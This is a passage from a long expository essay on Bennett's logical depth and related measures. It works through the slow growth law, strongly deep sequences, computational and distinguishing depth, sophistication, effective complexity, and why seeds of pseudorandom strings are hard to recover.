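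The physicist Wojciech Zurek asked Bennett how logical depth compares with thermodynamic depth, a measure that Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels had proposed. Thermodynamic depth is roughly the amount of information needed to single out the path by which a system reached its present state from all the paths it might have taken. Bennett answered that it depends on the system's history and not just its state. As he understood it, an igneous rock would have a large thermodynamic depth because so much heat dissipated while it formed. Two identical rocks must have the same logical depth, but their thermodynamic depths could differ if their pasts did. Thermodynamic depth is therefore closer to the ordinary idea of how much history something has been through. But calculating it requires already knowing that history, so it can't be used to infer a rock's past from the rock alone.

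Bennett found a pull tab from a beer can on the ground outside his hotel. He thought it so implausible, except as a by-product of something like biological evolution, that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* contains a similar claim, that a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution.

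Bennett gives no estimate for the pull tab, and the claim depends on one. Suppose that a drawing program describes the shape of the tab in 1,000 bits, so that the monkey types it with probability 2^(−1000). For the tab to be deep at a significance of 200 bits, slow programs must produce the same shape with a probability of at least about 2^(−800). These programs would simulate a planet, let life evolve on it and then locate the tab. The monkey has to type the physical laws, the starting conditions and directions to the right spot, and the accidents of evolution and of beer-can design have to come out right. Perhaps 800 bits are enough, but it isn't obvious. A drop of blood is a much better candidate than a pull tab, because a genome runs to billions of bits, so the fast programs that produce it could be longer than the slow ones by many more bits.

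Depth can also disappear. When asked at the talk about the complexity of a bacterial culture after the bacteria have died, Bennett replied that it is probably still deep immediately afterwards, but shallow once everything has decayed to an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and so on. His 2012 post gives a more precise example, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. A cell's next colour differs from its previous colour exactly when two of its four nearest neighbours are currently black. If the row starts in a simple pattern, its depth at first rises steadily with the number of steps. But if the whole state takes N bits to write down, it is typically shallow again after something like 2^N steps.

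This happens because a program that recreates the state by running the rule must include the number of steps, and a typical number of that size takes about N bits to write. The print program is about as short and much faster. Bennett writes that the evidence of the history has "become degraded to the point of statistical insignificance". Yet the state still determines the whole history, since the rule also works backwards and one can compute each earlier row from the two that follow it. So a state can be shallow after an eventful history even when, in principle, none of that history is lost.

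Bennett says the solid earth preserves more of its history than the sun and can go on getting deeper. The ratio of hydrogen to helium in the sun is evidence of its age, but the sun's hot, turbulent interior probably wipes out details such as the positions of past sunspots fairly quickly. Copying a deep string, padding it with zeros or random digits, or sending it through a noisy channel leaves it about as deep, although the noise lowers its significance. Bennett also imagines an earth on which pseudorandom choices replaced every accident in its history. Its organisms would have very small K but about the same depth as ours.

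An object can also determine a long computation without being evidence that anyone has carried it out. Bennett calls such objects ambitious. The program for the 28-hour hash chain is an example, since anyone could write it in a few minutes without running it. The chain's output is evidence that someone ran the program.

### Two shallow strings that are deep together

Let x be a deep string of N bits and r a string of N coin tosses. Let y be their XOR, which has a 1 wherever r and x differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The string r is almost certainly incompressible and therefore shallow. So is y, because every possible y is equally likely. But a very short program can recover x in roughly N steps by XORing r with y. By the slow growth law, r and y together must therefore be about as deep as x.

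For instance, let x be the 1,024,000-bit string sampled from the hash chain, and assume again that the hash has no shortcut. The shortest program for the pair x and r contains r verbatim and the short program for the chain. It is a little over 1,024,000 bits long and runs for 28 hours. A program that stores both strings is 2,048,000 bits long and finishes almost at once. Programs of intermediate length can store some blocks of x, which saves as much time as it does for x alone.

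Bennett uses the example to show that one can make a deep object quickly by putting two shallow ones side by side, if they are deeply correlated. This doesn't violate the slow growth law, because the law applies to the whole input, and r and y together are already deep even when they are kept apart and neither shows any sign of it. An investigator who has only y can learn nothing about x or the 28 hours of computing behind it, even with unlimited time, because every x is compatible with y for some choice of r. In Bennett's terminology, r and y are deep relative to one another, meaning that the short programs that turn one into the other are all slow.

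Bennett thinks something like the reverse is more common in nature. A deep object contaminates its surroundings and makes them deep too, as he supposes the pull tab did to the ground.

### Infinite sequences

For an infinite sequence, one can ask how the depth of its first n bits changes as n grows, which removes the need to choose a significance level. A sequence X is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t(n), the difference between K^t and K for its first n bits eventually exceeds every constant. The limit can be any function that a program can calculate, even one that grows far faster than 2^n. Bennett proved that no sequence a program can print is strongly deep, so the digits of pi and the output of any hash chain are shallow by this standard. Almost all sequences of coin tosses are shallow too.

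For strong depth, the slow growth law is that if X is strongly deep and can be computed from Y within some computable time limit, then Y is also strongly deep. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a short proof that replaces time limits with weightings. A weighting w assigns each finite string a probability that a program can calculate, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. X is strongly deep exactly when, for every weighting w, P divided by w on the first n bits of X grows without limit as n increases. Every weighting therefore underrates X by a growing factor compared with P, the monkey's probability.

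Let F be the process that turns inputs into outputs, let w be any weighting of the inputs, and let w′(τ) be the sum of w over all the inputs that F turns into τ. Assign to each input σ the number w(σ) × P(F(σ)) / w′(F(σ)). The numbers for the inputs that F turns into a given τ add up to P(τ), so the numbers for all inputs add up to at most 1. A program can approximate them from below. P is at least as large as any assignment of this kind, up to a constant factor, so P(σ)/w(σ) is at least a constant times P(F(σ))/w′(F(σ)). If the ratio on the right grows without limit, so does the one on the left. Unlike the argument with rpq, this proof does not use programs for particular strings.

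The law depends on using self-delimiting programs. Moser and Stephan (2015), in *Depth, Highness and DNR Degrees*, define depth with the plain complexity C, for which programs need not mark their own end, and show that the law then fails. Take any sequence A and build a sequence B that is 0 everywhere except at positions 2^(2^p), where it copies the pth bit of A. One can quickly compute A from B, so if A is deep, the law implies that B is deep too.

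To show that B is never deep in the plain sense, let m be the first few bits of A read as a binary number, and let n be an incompressible number between 2^m and 2^(m+1). The first n bits of B determine n, so their plain complexity is at least about m. But a program can quickly reproduce them from the binary form of n alone, because the number of digits in n gives m, and m gives the first few bits of A, which are all the bits of A that B has used by position n. So for infinitely many n, the first n bits of B have a fast description whose length is within a constant of the shortest.

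The length of a plain program gives the machine information beyond the program's bits, and in this example that is all the information about A the machine needs. A self-delimiting program would need extra bits to encode it. For a single string of a million bits, the difference is at most a few dozen bits and hardly matters, but it is important for infinite sequences because strong depth only requires the gap to exceed every constant, however slowly. Moser and Stephan also prove that most random sequences are still shallow in the plain sense.

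### Useful sequences are deep

Bennett's main example of a strongly deep sequence is the halting sequence, whose ith bit is 1 if the ith program halts. Its first n bits contain only about log n bits of information, because they can be computed from the number of the first n programs that halt. One runs all n programs until that many have halted, and the rest never will. By contrast, the first n bits of a sequence of coin tosses contain about n bits of information.

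Even so, the halting sequence is far more useful than a random one. To find any bit of any computable sequence, one can write a program that computes the bit and halts only if it is 1, then look up that program in the halting sequence. For someone limited to polynomial time, a random sequence helps only with problems that a randomised algorithm can already solve in polynomial time.

In *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz proved that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. A sequence is weakly useful if there is a single computable time limit within which one can compute a non-negligible set of the computable sequences from it. Roughly, a set of computable sequences is negligible if one program can, for every k, enclose it in a collection that coin tossing would hit with probability at most 2^(−k).

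The proof that weakly useful sequences are strongly deep relies mainly on the slow growth law. For any time limit t, the computable sequences that are shallow relative to t form a negligible set, so some computable sequence that is deep relative to t can be computed quickly from any weakly useful sequence. By the slow growth law, the weakly useful sequence must then be deep relative to a somewhat smaller limit. This holds for every t, so the weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. No computable sequence is strongly deep, but the proof can use a different computable sequence for each t.

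An object's usefulness depends on how quickly its information can be extracted, as well as on what that information is. Chaitin's Omega, the probability that the monkey's program halts, also contains the answers to the halting problem, in exponentially fewer bits. But *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* points out that extracting these answers takes so long that Omega is shallow, and indeed random.

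A deep sequence need not be useful, and its computational power depends on the size of the gap between K^t and K. Moser and Stephan show that if the gap is at least a fixed fraction of n, the sequence can be used to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. Conversely, every sequence with that power can compute, and be computed from, a sequence with such a gap. A gap that merely exceeds every constant guarantees much less. *Lowness and Logical Depth* constructs a strongly deep set whose members a program can list and which is "superlow", meaning roughly that having access to it makes the halting problem no harder. This set can't be weakly useful, because weakly useful sequences have gaps that grow at a computable rate, and a set this weak cannot have such gaps.

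### Sequences that coin tosses cannot produce

Bennett also called a sequence weakly deep if no process with a computable time limit can make it from a random sequence. Every strongly deep sequence is weakly deep, since otherwise the slow growth law would make some random sequence strongly deep, but some weakly deep sequences are not strongly deep. Coin tossing produces a weakly deep sequence with probability 0, but such sequences are common in another sense. Juedes and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns extending a finite string forever, and one player can always force the result to be weakly deep but not strongly deep.

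Bienvenu and Porter found many new examples of strongly deep sequences by studying classes of sequences. They considered classes for which a program can eventually rule out every sequence that doesn't belong. Such a class is deep if, for any program that can toss coins and run for unlimited time, the chance of producing the first n bits of some member falls to zero at a computable rate as n grows. One deep class consists of all the ways to label every statement of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the standard axioms.

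Every member of a deep class is strongly deep. To prove this, fix a time limit t and choose lengths h(1), h(2) and so on such that the length-h(k) beginnings of members have a total probability of at most 2^(−2k). For each k, a program can rule out other strings of length h(k) until those that remain have a total time-limited probability of at most 2^(−2k), and then multiply the probability of each remaining string by 2^k. The new probabilities add up to at most 1 over all k, so the algorithmic probability P must be at least as large, up to a constant factor. P therefore exceeds the time-limited probability of each member's length-h(k) beginning by a factor of about 2^k, which is a gap of about k bits.

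Bienvenu and Porter also show that the set of strongly deep sequences is negligible in a different sense from that of Juedes and colleagues. A program with unlimited time and coin tosses has probability 0 of producing such a sequence. This is a much stronger statement than the slow growth law, which rules out only fast processes. If someone could show us an entire strongly deep sequence, we should conclude that no computation, however long, had produced it. The probability isn't 0 for weakly deep sequences, because a program with no time limit can sometimes compute one from a random sequence.

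Finite strings are closer to sequences that are deep relative to one fixed time limit. Bienvenu and Porter show that, for any computable t and any constant c, some randomized program has a positive probability of producing a sequence for which K^t exceeds K by at least c bits on all sufficiently long prefixes. An observer could still attribute such a sequence to an ordinary computation that took longer than t.

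## Computational depth, which counts bits instead of steps

The gap between K^t and K, which measured the depth of infinite sequences, also measures the depth of a single string. *Computational Depth* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues; first version 2001, full version 2006) defines the basic computational depth of a string x at time t as K^t(x) − K(x), the number of extra bits that a description of x needs if it has to run within t steps. Computational depth fixes the time, usually as a function of the length n of x, such as n², and counts the extra bits, whereas logical depth fixes the number of extra bits and measures the time.

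Computational depth is meant to be a simpler definition than Bennett's that still separates useful information from random information. Sequences of coin tosses and strings of zeros, which are shallow by Bennett's definition, also have a computational depth close to zero. A string x has large computational depth only if it has short programs and all of them need more than t steps.

### One curve, read in two directions

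Suppose we plot K^t(x) against t for an n-bit string x. When t allows little more than copying, the shortest program is usually one that stores x and prints it, so the curve starts at about n bits. With more time, more programs can finish, so the curve never rises. It drops whenever a shorter, slower program has time to finish, and is otherwise flat. It reaches its minimum, K(x), when the fastest of the shortest programs halts. The computational depth of x at time t is the height of the curve above K(x).

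The logical depth of x at significance b is the first time t at which the basic computational depth, K^t(x) − K(x), is at most b. If the fastest program within b bits of K(x) takes d steps, then K^d(x) is at most K(x) + b. Before step d, no program that short has finished, so the difference is still more than b. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) describe basic computational depth as one of Bennett's tentative definitions with the coordinates, time and excess program length, exchanged.

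The two hash-chain strings from Bennett's tradeoff between length and time have very different curves. One is built from 4,000 samples taken along the chain, and the other from the final state only. Assuming again that the hash has no shortcut, their depths in bits are roughly as follows.

| Hash applications allowed | Sampled string: depth in bits | String from the final state: depth in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
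| 4,000 | about 1,020,000 | 108 |
| 10^11 | about 922,000 | 108 |
| 5 × 10^11 | about 512,000 | 108 |
| just over 10^12 | 0 | 0 |

At a significance of 100 bits, both strings have the same logical depth, but counting bits shows that the second string's depth depends on 108 bits. However, we can't tell from a computational depth of 922,000 bits at 10^11 applications whether the shortest program needs ten times as long or 10^100 times as long, because one point on the curve doesn't determine the rest.

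The two measures match exactly only if logical depth admits all programs whose length is within b bits of K(x). Bennett tried this version before moving on to algorithmic probability and b-incompressible programs. Papers on computational depth also mix up the versions. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2018) presents the K(x) + b version as Bennett's final definition, but Vereshchagin and Shen quote that definition, and it uses b-incompressible programs. *Computational Depth of Infinite Strings Revisited* (Antunes, Costa and colleagues, 2007) defines logical depth by algorithmic probability and then states that it equals the first t at which K^t − K is at most b, but nobody has proved this for that definition.

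### Does a string that is likely to arise quickly have a short, fast program?

The difficulty is how K^t(x) relates to P_t(x), the probability that a program typed at random prints x within t steps. P_t(x) is at least 2^(−K^t(x)), the contribution of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Nobody knows whether P_t(x) can be much larger, that is, whether the coding theorem fails under time limits. If it can, Bennett's "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow" objects exist.

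*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* contains a theorem that would nearly settle the matter, but its proof bounds logical depth in the wrong direction. The theorem states that if K^t(x) exceeds K(x) by b bits, then the logical depth of x, measured by probability, is at least t at a significance only slightly above b. The proof shows only that programs running within t steps contribute at least about 2^(−b) of P(x). This already follows from the shortest t-step program alone, and it implies that the logical depth is at most t.

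The coding theorem still holds if we allow exponentially more time. A computation of t steps can read at most t random bits, so in roughly 2^t steps a program can simulate all such computations, calculate P_t for every string, and assign x a codeword of about −log₂ P_t(x) bits. This is enough for infinite sequences, because strong depth requires the gap to grow under every computable time limit, and an exponentially larger computable limit is still computable. K^t and time-bounded probability therefore classify the same sequences as deep, as *Relativized depth* (2021) notes. The result doesn't help with a claim about 10^12 steps, because the simulation would take roughly 2^(10^12) steps.

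Complexity theorists have found a variant of K^t that avoids the problem. The probabilistic complexity pK^t(x) is the smallest s such that, for at least two thirds of all strings r of random bits, some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps when it can read r. The string in the earlier example is quick to compute with the help of almost any 1,000 random bits. Those bits count toward K^t because the program has to contain them, but not toward pK^t, because the program can read them from r. A coding theorem holds for pK^t, up to a polynomial increase in time and a logarithmic term in length. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), its coding properties are one reason pK^t has been so useful in recent years.

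### How many strings are deep

Earlier constructions produced one deep string of each length, but Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues prove that there are exponentially many. For any ε between 0 and 1, at least 2^(εn) strings of length n have a depth of at least (1 − ε)n − c log n bits at time 2^n, where c is a constant.

For the proof, take n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Cross off every 1,000-bit string that a program of at most 998 bits prints within 2^1000 steps. By the counting argument, more than 2^999 strings remain, and each has a time-bounded complexity of at least 999 bits. Let D be the first 2^100 of them in alphabetical order, about 10^30 strings.

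Without the time limit, a member of D is easy to describe. A program can repeat the crossing-off and then print, say, the 57th string that remains. The program needs 100 bits for the position, about 20 bits for the number 1,000, and a fixed set of instructions. If the instructions take 300 bits, K(x) is at most about 420, and the depth of x at time 2^1000 is at least about 580 bits. If the instructions take several thousand bits, the strings have to be longer, as in Bennett's construction. At n = 100,000 the same argument gives 2^10,000 strings with a depth of roughly 90,000 bits minus a few thousand.

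The crossing-off takes about 2^999 simulations of 2^1000 steps each. So the curve for a string in D is still at 999 bits or more after 2^1000 steps and has dropped to about 420 bits by roughly 2^2000 steps.

Deep strings are still rare. In the example, D contains one in every 2^900 strings. D can't be much larger, because a string with a gap of g bits has K(x) of at most about n − g, and only about 2^(n−g) strings have descriptions that short.

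### Algorithms that are slow only on deep inputs

Some algorithms take exponential time on a few inputs and are fast on almost all others. Making "almost all" precise requires a probability for each input and a definition of average speed. The ordinary average of the running time works badly. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^n steps on one input of length n and n steps on each of the others. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the average is about n + 1. On a machine that squares every running time, the slow input takes 4^n steps, and the average rises to about 2^n.

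Under Levin's definition, a running time T is polynomial on average for a distribution μ if, for some ε greater than 0, the sum of T(x)^ε μ(x)/|x| over all inputs x is finite, where |x| is the length of x. If a slower machine squares the running times, halving ε leaves the sum unchanged, so they are still polynomial on average.

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues use the time-bounded universal distribution, which gives x the weight 2^(−K^t(x)) and so favours inputs with short, fast programs. They prove that an algorithm's running time T is polynomial on average for this distribution if and only if there is a constant c with T(x) ≤ (|x| · 2^d(x))^c for every x, where d(x) = K^t(x) − K(x) is the depth of x. Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm may therefore take time at most exponential in the depth of its input.

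For one half of the proof, suppose T(x) equals (|x| · 2^d(x))^c, and choose ε = 1/c. Then T(x)^ε/|x| is 2^d(x), or 2^(K^t(x) − K(x)). Multiplying by the weight 2^(−K^t(x)) cancels K^t(x) and leaves 2^(−K(x)). Because programs are self-delimiting, Kraft's inequality says that the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x is at most 1, so Levin's sum is finite.

For the other half, suppose Levin's sum is finite for some ε. Take all strings x of length n with running time between 2^i and 2^(i+1) and K^t(x) = j, and suppose there are about 2^r of them.

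1. Each of these strings contributes at least 2^(iε) · 2^(−j)/n to the sum, so together they contribute about 2^(r + iε − j)/n. Since the sum is finite, iε is at most j − r plus a term of order log n.
2. A program can list the group from n, i and j, so each member has a description of about r bits, its position in the list. K(x) is therefore at most r plus a term of order log n.
3. Combining the two, iε is at most K^t(x) − K(x) plus a term of order log n. The running time is about 2^i, so it is at most exponential in the depth plus log n.

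The theorem holds because deep inputs are unlikely. By the same cancellation, the inputs with depth at least d have a total weight of at most 2^(−d). An algorithm's running time can double with each extra bit of depth and still be polynomial on average, since each extra bit halves this bound. If we let t grow without limit, K^t falls to K and every depth becomes zero. An algorithm that is polynomial on average must then be polynomial on every input, which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had already proved for the distribution without a time limit.

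The theorem also has implications for inputs that people actually meet. If a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the cumulative probabilities of a distribution, the time-bounded universal distribution gives every string at least a comparable weight. An algorithm with running time exponential in depth therefore runs in polynomial time on average for all such distributions. The converse needs a larger family, the distributions that a polynomial-time randomised process can sample from. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time on average for all of these must have a running time exponential in depth, because one of them is close to the time-bounded universal distribution. To sample from it, one picks a length n, picks a program length up to n, tosses coins to fill in the program, and runs it for t steps. The two families probably differ, because a polynomial-time computable distribution that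 gives every string a weight comparable to 2^(−K^t(x)) could exist only if there were no pseudorandom generators.

### Depth as a statistical test

Levin's randomness deficiency measures how badly a probability distribution μ accounts for a string x. It is log₂(P(x)/μ(x)), or about −log₂ μ(x) − K(x). If μ is a fair coin and x is 1,000 bits long, μ(x) is 2^(−1000). If K(x) is 700, the deficiency is 300 bits, and a fair coin produces a deficiency that large with probability at most 2^(−300).

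*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* shows that both kinds of depth can be expressed in terms of randomness deficiency. Computational depth at time t is the deficiency of x for the weights 2^(−K^t(x)). Logical depth, in Bennett's probability version, is the first t at which the deficiency of x for P_t is at most b. This is Bennett's test of the hypothesis that x originated quickly, and Bienvenu and Porter use a closely related ratio for infinite sequences.

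The two measures therefore test slightly different hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of x comes only from its single shortest fast program if we use K^t, but from all its fast programs combined if we use P_t. If P_t(x) can be much larger than 2^(−K^t(x)), Bennett's version, which uses P_t, is more reliable evidence about the past.

### Depth in work from 2025 and 2026

Complexity theorists have recently used depth to study how easy problems can be on average while staying hard in the worst case. NP contains the problems of deciding whether some y satisfies a condition that is quick to check. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to problems such as deciding whether some y satisfies such a condition for every z. Heuristica is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every distribution that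 can be sampled efficiently. Nobody has ruled out such a world, either for NP or for the whole hierarchy.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that illustrates why running times exponential in depth arise. The paper assumes that pK^t can be approximated efficiently, even for programs that may consult an oracle for problems in the hierarchy. This approximation must distinguish strings with a small pK^t from strings whose complexity is larger by a logarithmic term even when the time limit is polynomially larger. The proof of the chain rule for K breaks down under time limits, but a time-bounded version holds under this assumption.

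Let x be an input and y its alphabetically first solution, if it has one. A program with the oracle can find y from x quickly, so describing the pair takes hardly more bits than describing x. By the time-bounded chain rule, an ordinary fast program that is given x then needs only about pK^t(x) − K(x) bits to print y, where programs for x may use the oracle. This difference is the depth of x, so trying every program of that length takes time exponential in the depth. Most inputs of length n have a depth of order log n, and for those the search takes polynomial time.

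In the worst case, the depth could be close to n, so we have to choose the time limits well. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, it can be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps in the worst case. We can see why the bound has this form from the curve. Suppose we square the time limit k times in a row. The curve can fall by only about n bits in total, so during at least one of the squarings it falls by at most about n/k bits. But k can't be large, because k squarings turn a time limit of n² into n^(2^(k+1)). If k is half of log₂ n, the limit stays well below 2^(n/log n), and the smallest fall is at most about 2n/log n bits.

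If the time limit could grow by a fixed polynomial number of steps each time, n + 1 increases would be enough to find a stretch on which the curve falls by at most about one bit, and the final limit would still be polynomial. But the approximation algorithm would then have to distinguish a limit of t steps from a limit of t plus a polynomial in n, which may be harder than the coarser task of distinguishing t from a power of t. Goldberg and colleagues prove that an implication from the coarse algorithm to the fine one is equivalent to ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy. They also construct an oracle relative to which the coarse problem is easy and the fine one isn't, so standard arguments that hold relative to every oracle cannot prove this implication.

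Other recent uses of depth are more practical. A proof of space is a protocol in which one party shows another that it has set aside a certain amount of memory. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) builds such protocols from functions f that take time T to compute but for which K^t(f(x)|x) is high when t is much less than T. Since K(f(x)|x) is at most about the length of a program for f, the output is, in this section's terms, deep given the input. *On One-Way Functions, the Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2025) ties the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert to a K^t problem restricted to shallow inputs.

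### Time limits shorter than the string

A program needs at least n steps to print a string of n bits, so K^t makes no sense for t smaller than n. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues avoid this problem by having the program compute single bits instead of the whole string. A description of x consists of a program p and a data string r, and p must compute any requested bit of x within t steps, looking up whichever parts of r it needs. The time-bounded complexity is the smallest total length of p and r, and the depth is again this complexity minus the complexity without a time limit.

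Computational depth also applies to sets of strings, each encoded as an infinite sequence with a 1 for every string in the set. A set is shallow if, for some k and all large N, the first N bits of its sequence have depth at most (log N)^k with time bound t = (log N)^k. Random sets are shallow, and so are sparse sets, which contain only polynomially many strings of each length.

Suppose a program with no time limit can compute a set B, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide B if it may ask which strings belong to some shallow set A. Then B has polynomial-size circuits, meaning that for each input length n, a fixed circuit of size polynomial in n decides B. Two older results, one for sparse A and one for random A, are special cases. If such a B is NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most complexity theorists think doesn't happen.

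The proof relies on the idea that a shallow set can't contain much information specific to B. Consider all descriptions (p, r) of a certain length that would lead the algorithm to the correct answers on every input of length n. A true description of A is among them. If there were only a few, a program with unlimited running time could produce A's sequence from its position in this short list, and A would be deep. So a sizable fraction of all descriptions of that length must work. A known pseudorandom generator, whose output simple circuits can't distinguish from random bits, then produces one of them from a seed of polynomial length, and the seed can be built into the circuit for B.

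### Producing a string and recognising it

Basic depth limits the running time of only one of the two programs it compares, so Moser calls it "half polynomial" in *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings*. Distinguishing depth, the third notion in *Computational Depth*, limits both. It compares the shortest program that prints x within t₁ steps with the shortest program that recognises x within t₂ steps, meaning it accepts x and rejects every other string. Without time limits, the two lengths differ by at most a constant, because a program can find and print x by running the recogniser on all strings in order until it accepts one.

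With time limits, recognising a string sometimes seems to take a shorter program than printing it. Let N be the product of two 1,000-bit primes and let x be the smaller prime. Given N, a program of fixed length can quickly recognise x by checking that a candidate is prime, divides N and is smaller than the other factor. The shortest known program that prints x quickly from N contains about half of the bits of x and computes the rest by a known method. As far as anyone knows, the distinguishing depth of x given N is about 500 bits.

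Nobody has proved that this gap is real. If it were always at most of order log n, there would be a quick program of that length for printing x from N. Factoring would then be easy, because we could try all programs of that length, of which there are only polynomially many, and check each output by division. It would also be easy to find the solution of any formula that has exactly one solution.

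Distinguishing depth has its own slow growth theorem. Let f be a function that is computable in polynomial time, does not shrink its inputs by more than a polynomial factor, and sends at most m inputs to any one output. Then the distinguishing depth of f(x) exceeds that of x by at most 2 log₂ m plus a term of order log n, where the time limits for the two depths differ polynomially. If f is one-to-one, the excess is at most a constant.

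The proof combines two bounds. A program can print f(x) by printing x and applying f, so printing f(x) takes at most a constant number of bits more than printing x. When f is one-to-one, a program can recognise x by applying f to the candidate and running the recogniser for f(x) on the result, so recognising x takes at most a constant number of bits more than recognising f(x). Depth is the number of bits needed to print a string minus the number needed to recognise it, so applying f can raise it by at most a constant. When up to m inputs share an output, the recogniser must also single out x among them, which takes up to 2 log₂ m more bits, or 20 bits for m = 1,024.

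Bennett's slow growth law doesn't need a limit on m. It depends on the length of the program for f, but so does this theorem, through its constants. With the simpler definition, the theorem doesn't rule out that a function that throws away a lot of information could turn a shallow string into a deep one. Distinguishing depth can also be used to find satisfying assignments when enough of them are shallow.

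### Structure on the busy-beaver scale

One can often split a description of x into a part that states its regularities and a part that picks out x from all strings with the same regularities. For a million coin tosses with 900,000 heads, the first part gives the number of tosses and the number of heads, in about 40 bits plus a fixed program. The second part gives the position of x in the list of all strings of that length with that many heads, in about 469,000 bits. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest first part for which both parts together are within c bits of the shortest possible description. It measures how much of the description isn't noise, and it is tiny for the biased coin.

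*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that sophistication, which appears unrelated to time, agrees with logical depth up to a term of order log n if running times are measured on the scale of the Busy Beaver function. On that scale, a running time t counts as the smallest l for which BB(l) ≥ t. Vereshchagin and Shen prove a corresponding result for the whole curve of K^t.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a program of i bits lists a set of 2^j strings that includes x. A program that runs it and then picks out x is about i + j bits long. This longer program runs for about as long as the i-bit program, whose running time is at most BB(i) by definition.

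For the other direction, suppose that some program of i + j bits prints x within BB(i) steps. No program can calculate BB(i), but a program can approach it from below by running all programs of up to i bits and raising its estimate whenever one halts. This happens fewer than 2^(i+1) times. After each increase, it lists the new strings that programs of up to i + j bits print within the current estimate, and cuts each batch into pieces of at most 2^j strings. There are at most about 2^(i+1+j) strings, so the number of pieces is a few times 2^i, and x is in one of them. The index of that piece takes about i bits, and the position of x within it takes j.

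The scale is extremely coarse. For any computable function f, f(BB(i)) is at most BB(i + c) for some constant c, so a million steps and 2^1,000,000 steps are almost the same on this scale. A number like 10^12 takes about 40 bits to write down, so the 28-hour hash chain adds at most about 40 bits, plus a constant, to the sophistication of its output. The bound is similarly small for pi and for any computation that people could carry out. High sophistication requires running times longer than any short formula can express.

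Some strings have no good short model, but randomised algorithms are unlikely to produce them. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a randomised algorithm, even with unlimited time, generates an n-bit string without a good model of at most α bits with probability at most about 2^(−α), up to a factor polynomial in n. Such a string must contain about α bits of information about the halting problem. Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether any real-world data are of this kind.

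Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed, gives similar results. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made the definition exact in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. A theory of x is a probability distribution E for which x is a typical outcome. Its total information is K(E) plus the entropy of E, which is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one outcome. A theory is good if its total information exceeds K(x) by at most Δ bits, and the effective complexity of x is K(E) for the simplest good theory. For a string of n coin tosses, the uniform distribution is a good theory and takes only about log n bits to describe, so random strings have low effective complexity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła also prove that some strings have effective complexity close to their length.

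Their main theorem gives a small threshold, in bits, for any increasing computable function f. If the effective complexity of a string x exceeds this threshold, the logical depth of x exceeds f applied to the length of the shortest program for x. The function can be a tower of exponents as high as that length. The theorem requires x to be "well-behaved", a technical condition that most strings satisfy. For a million-bit string, the threshold is the sum of about 30 bits to specify the length of the shortest program, some bits to describe f and the significance level, and a constant.

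The proof is by contradiction. If x had a nearly shortest program that ran in fewer steps, one could take the uniform distribution over all strings that programs of about that length print within f steps. This distribution is easy to describe, x is typical of it, and its total information is close to K(x), so the effective complexity of x would be small.

Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth at the threshold to a phase transition. Below the threshold, depth can be as low as it is for coin tosses. For the hash chain it is 10^12 applications, which add at most a few dozen bits to the effective complexity. Measures of structure therefore miss the depth that a real history could produce. Measuring that depth requires the curve of K^t at ordinary values of t, where the result depends on hypotheses about shortcuts and on the choice of machine.

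## Why a quickly made object can still be hard to trace back

Logical depth and computational depth both concern the work of getting from a concise description to an object. Someone tracing an object's history must work back from the object to the description. This can take vastly more computation than making the object, even for a string that takes almost no work to make.

### A shallow string whose seeds nobody can find

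A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses, except with negligible probability. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. An ordinary computer can run it on 1,000 independent seeds and join the outputs into a million-bit string x in milliseconds.

The string x is shallow. A program that contains the 128,000 bits of seeds and the generator's code prints x almost at once, and it is close to the shortest program that prints x, even with no time limit. Different seeds almost always give different outputs, so there are about 2^128,000 possible strings x, and by the counting argument very few of them have a description much shorter than 128,000 bits. The program is therefore longer than the shortest one by at most the length of the generator's code, perhaps a few thousand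 bits.

For a well-designed generator, nobody knows a method of finding a seed that is much better than trying seeds one by one. A machine that tried 10^18 seeds per second would need about 10^13 years to try all 2^128. A fast method of finding seeds would disqualify the generator, because it would also be a fast way to tell the generator's outputs from coin tosses. One could apply the method to any 1,000-bit string and check whether the seed it returns reproduces the string. The generator's outputs would pass this check, and coin tosses would almost always fail it, because almost no sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a seed. Nobody has proved that any generator meets the definition, but cryptographers believe that many do.

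An observer without the seeds would mistake x for the result of a million coin tosses. Her estimate of K(x) would be about eight times too high, but she would correctly conclude that x is shallow.

Depth does make the search somewhat more expensive, because it raises the price of each guess. Take the string that the 28-hour hash chain produces from its final state only. To test one guess at the 128-bit seed, an observer has to run the whole chain, which takes 10^12 hash applications. That multiplies the cost of the search by about as much as 40 extra bits of seed would. (Systems that store passwords use deliberately slow hash functions for the same reason.)

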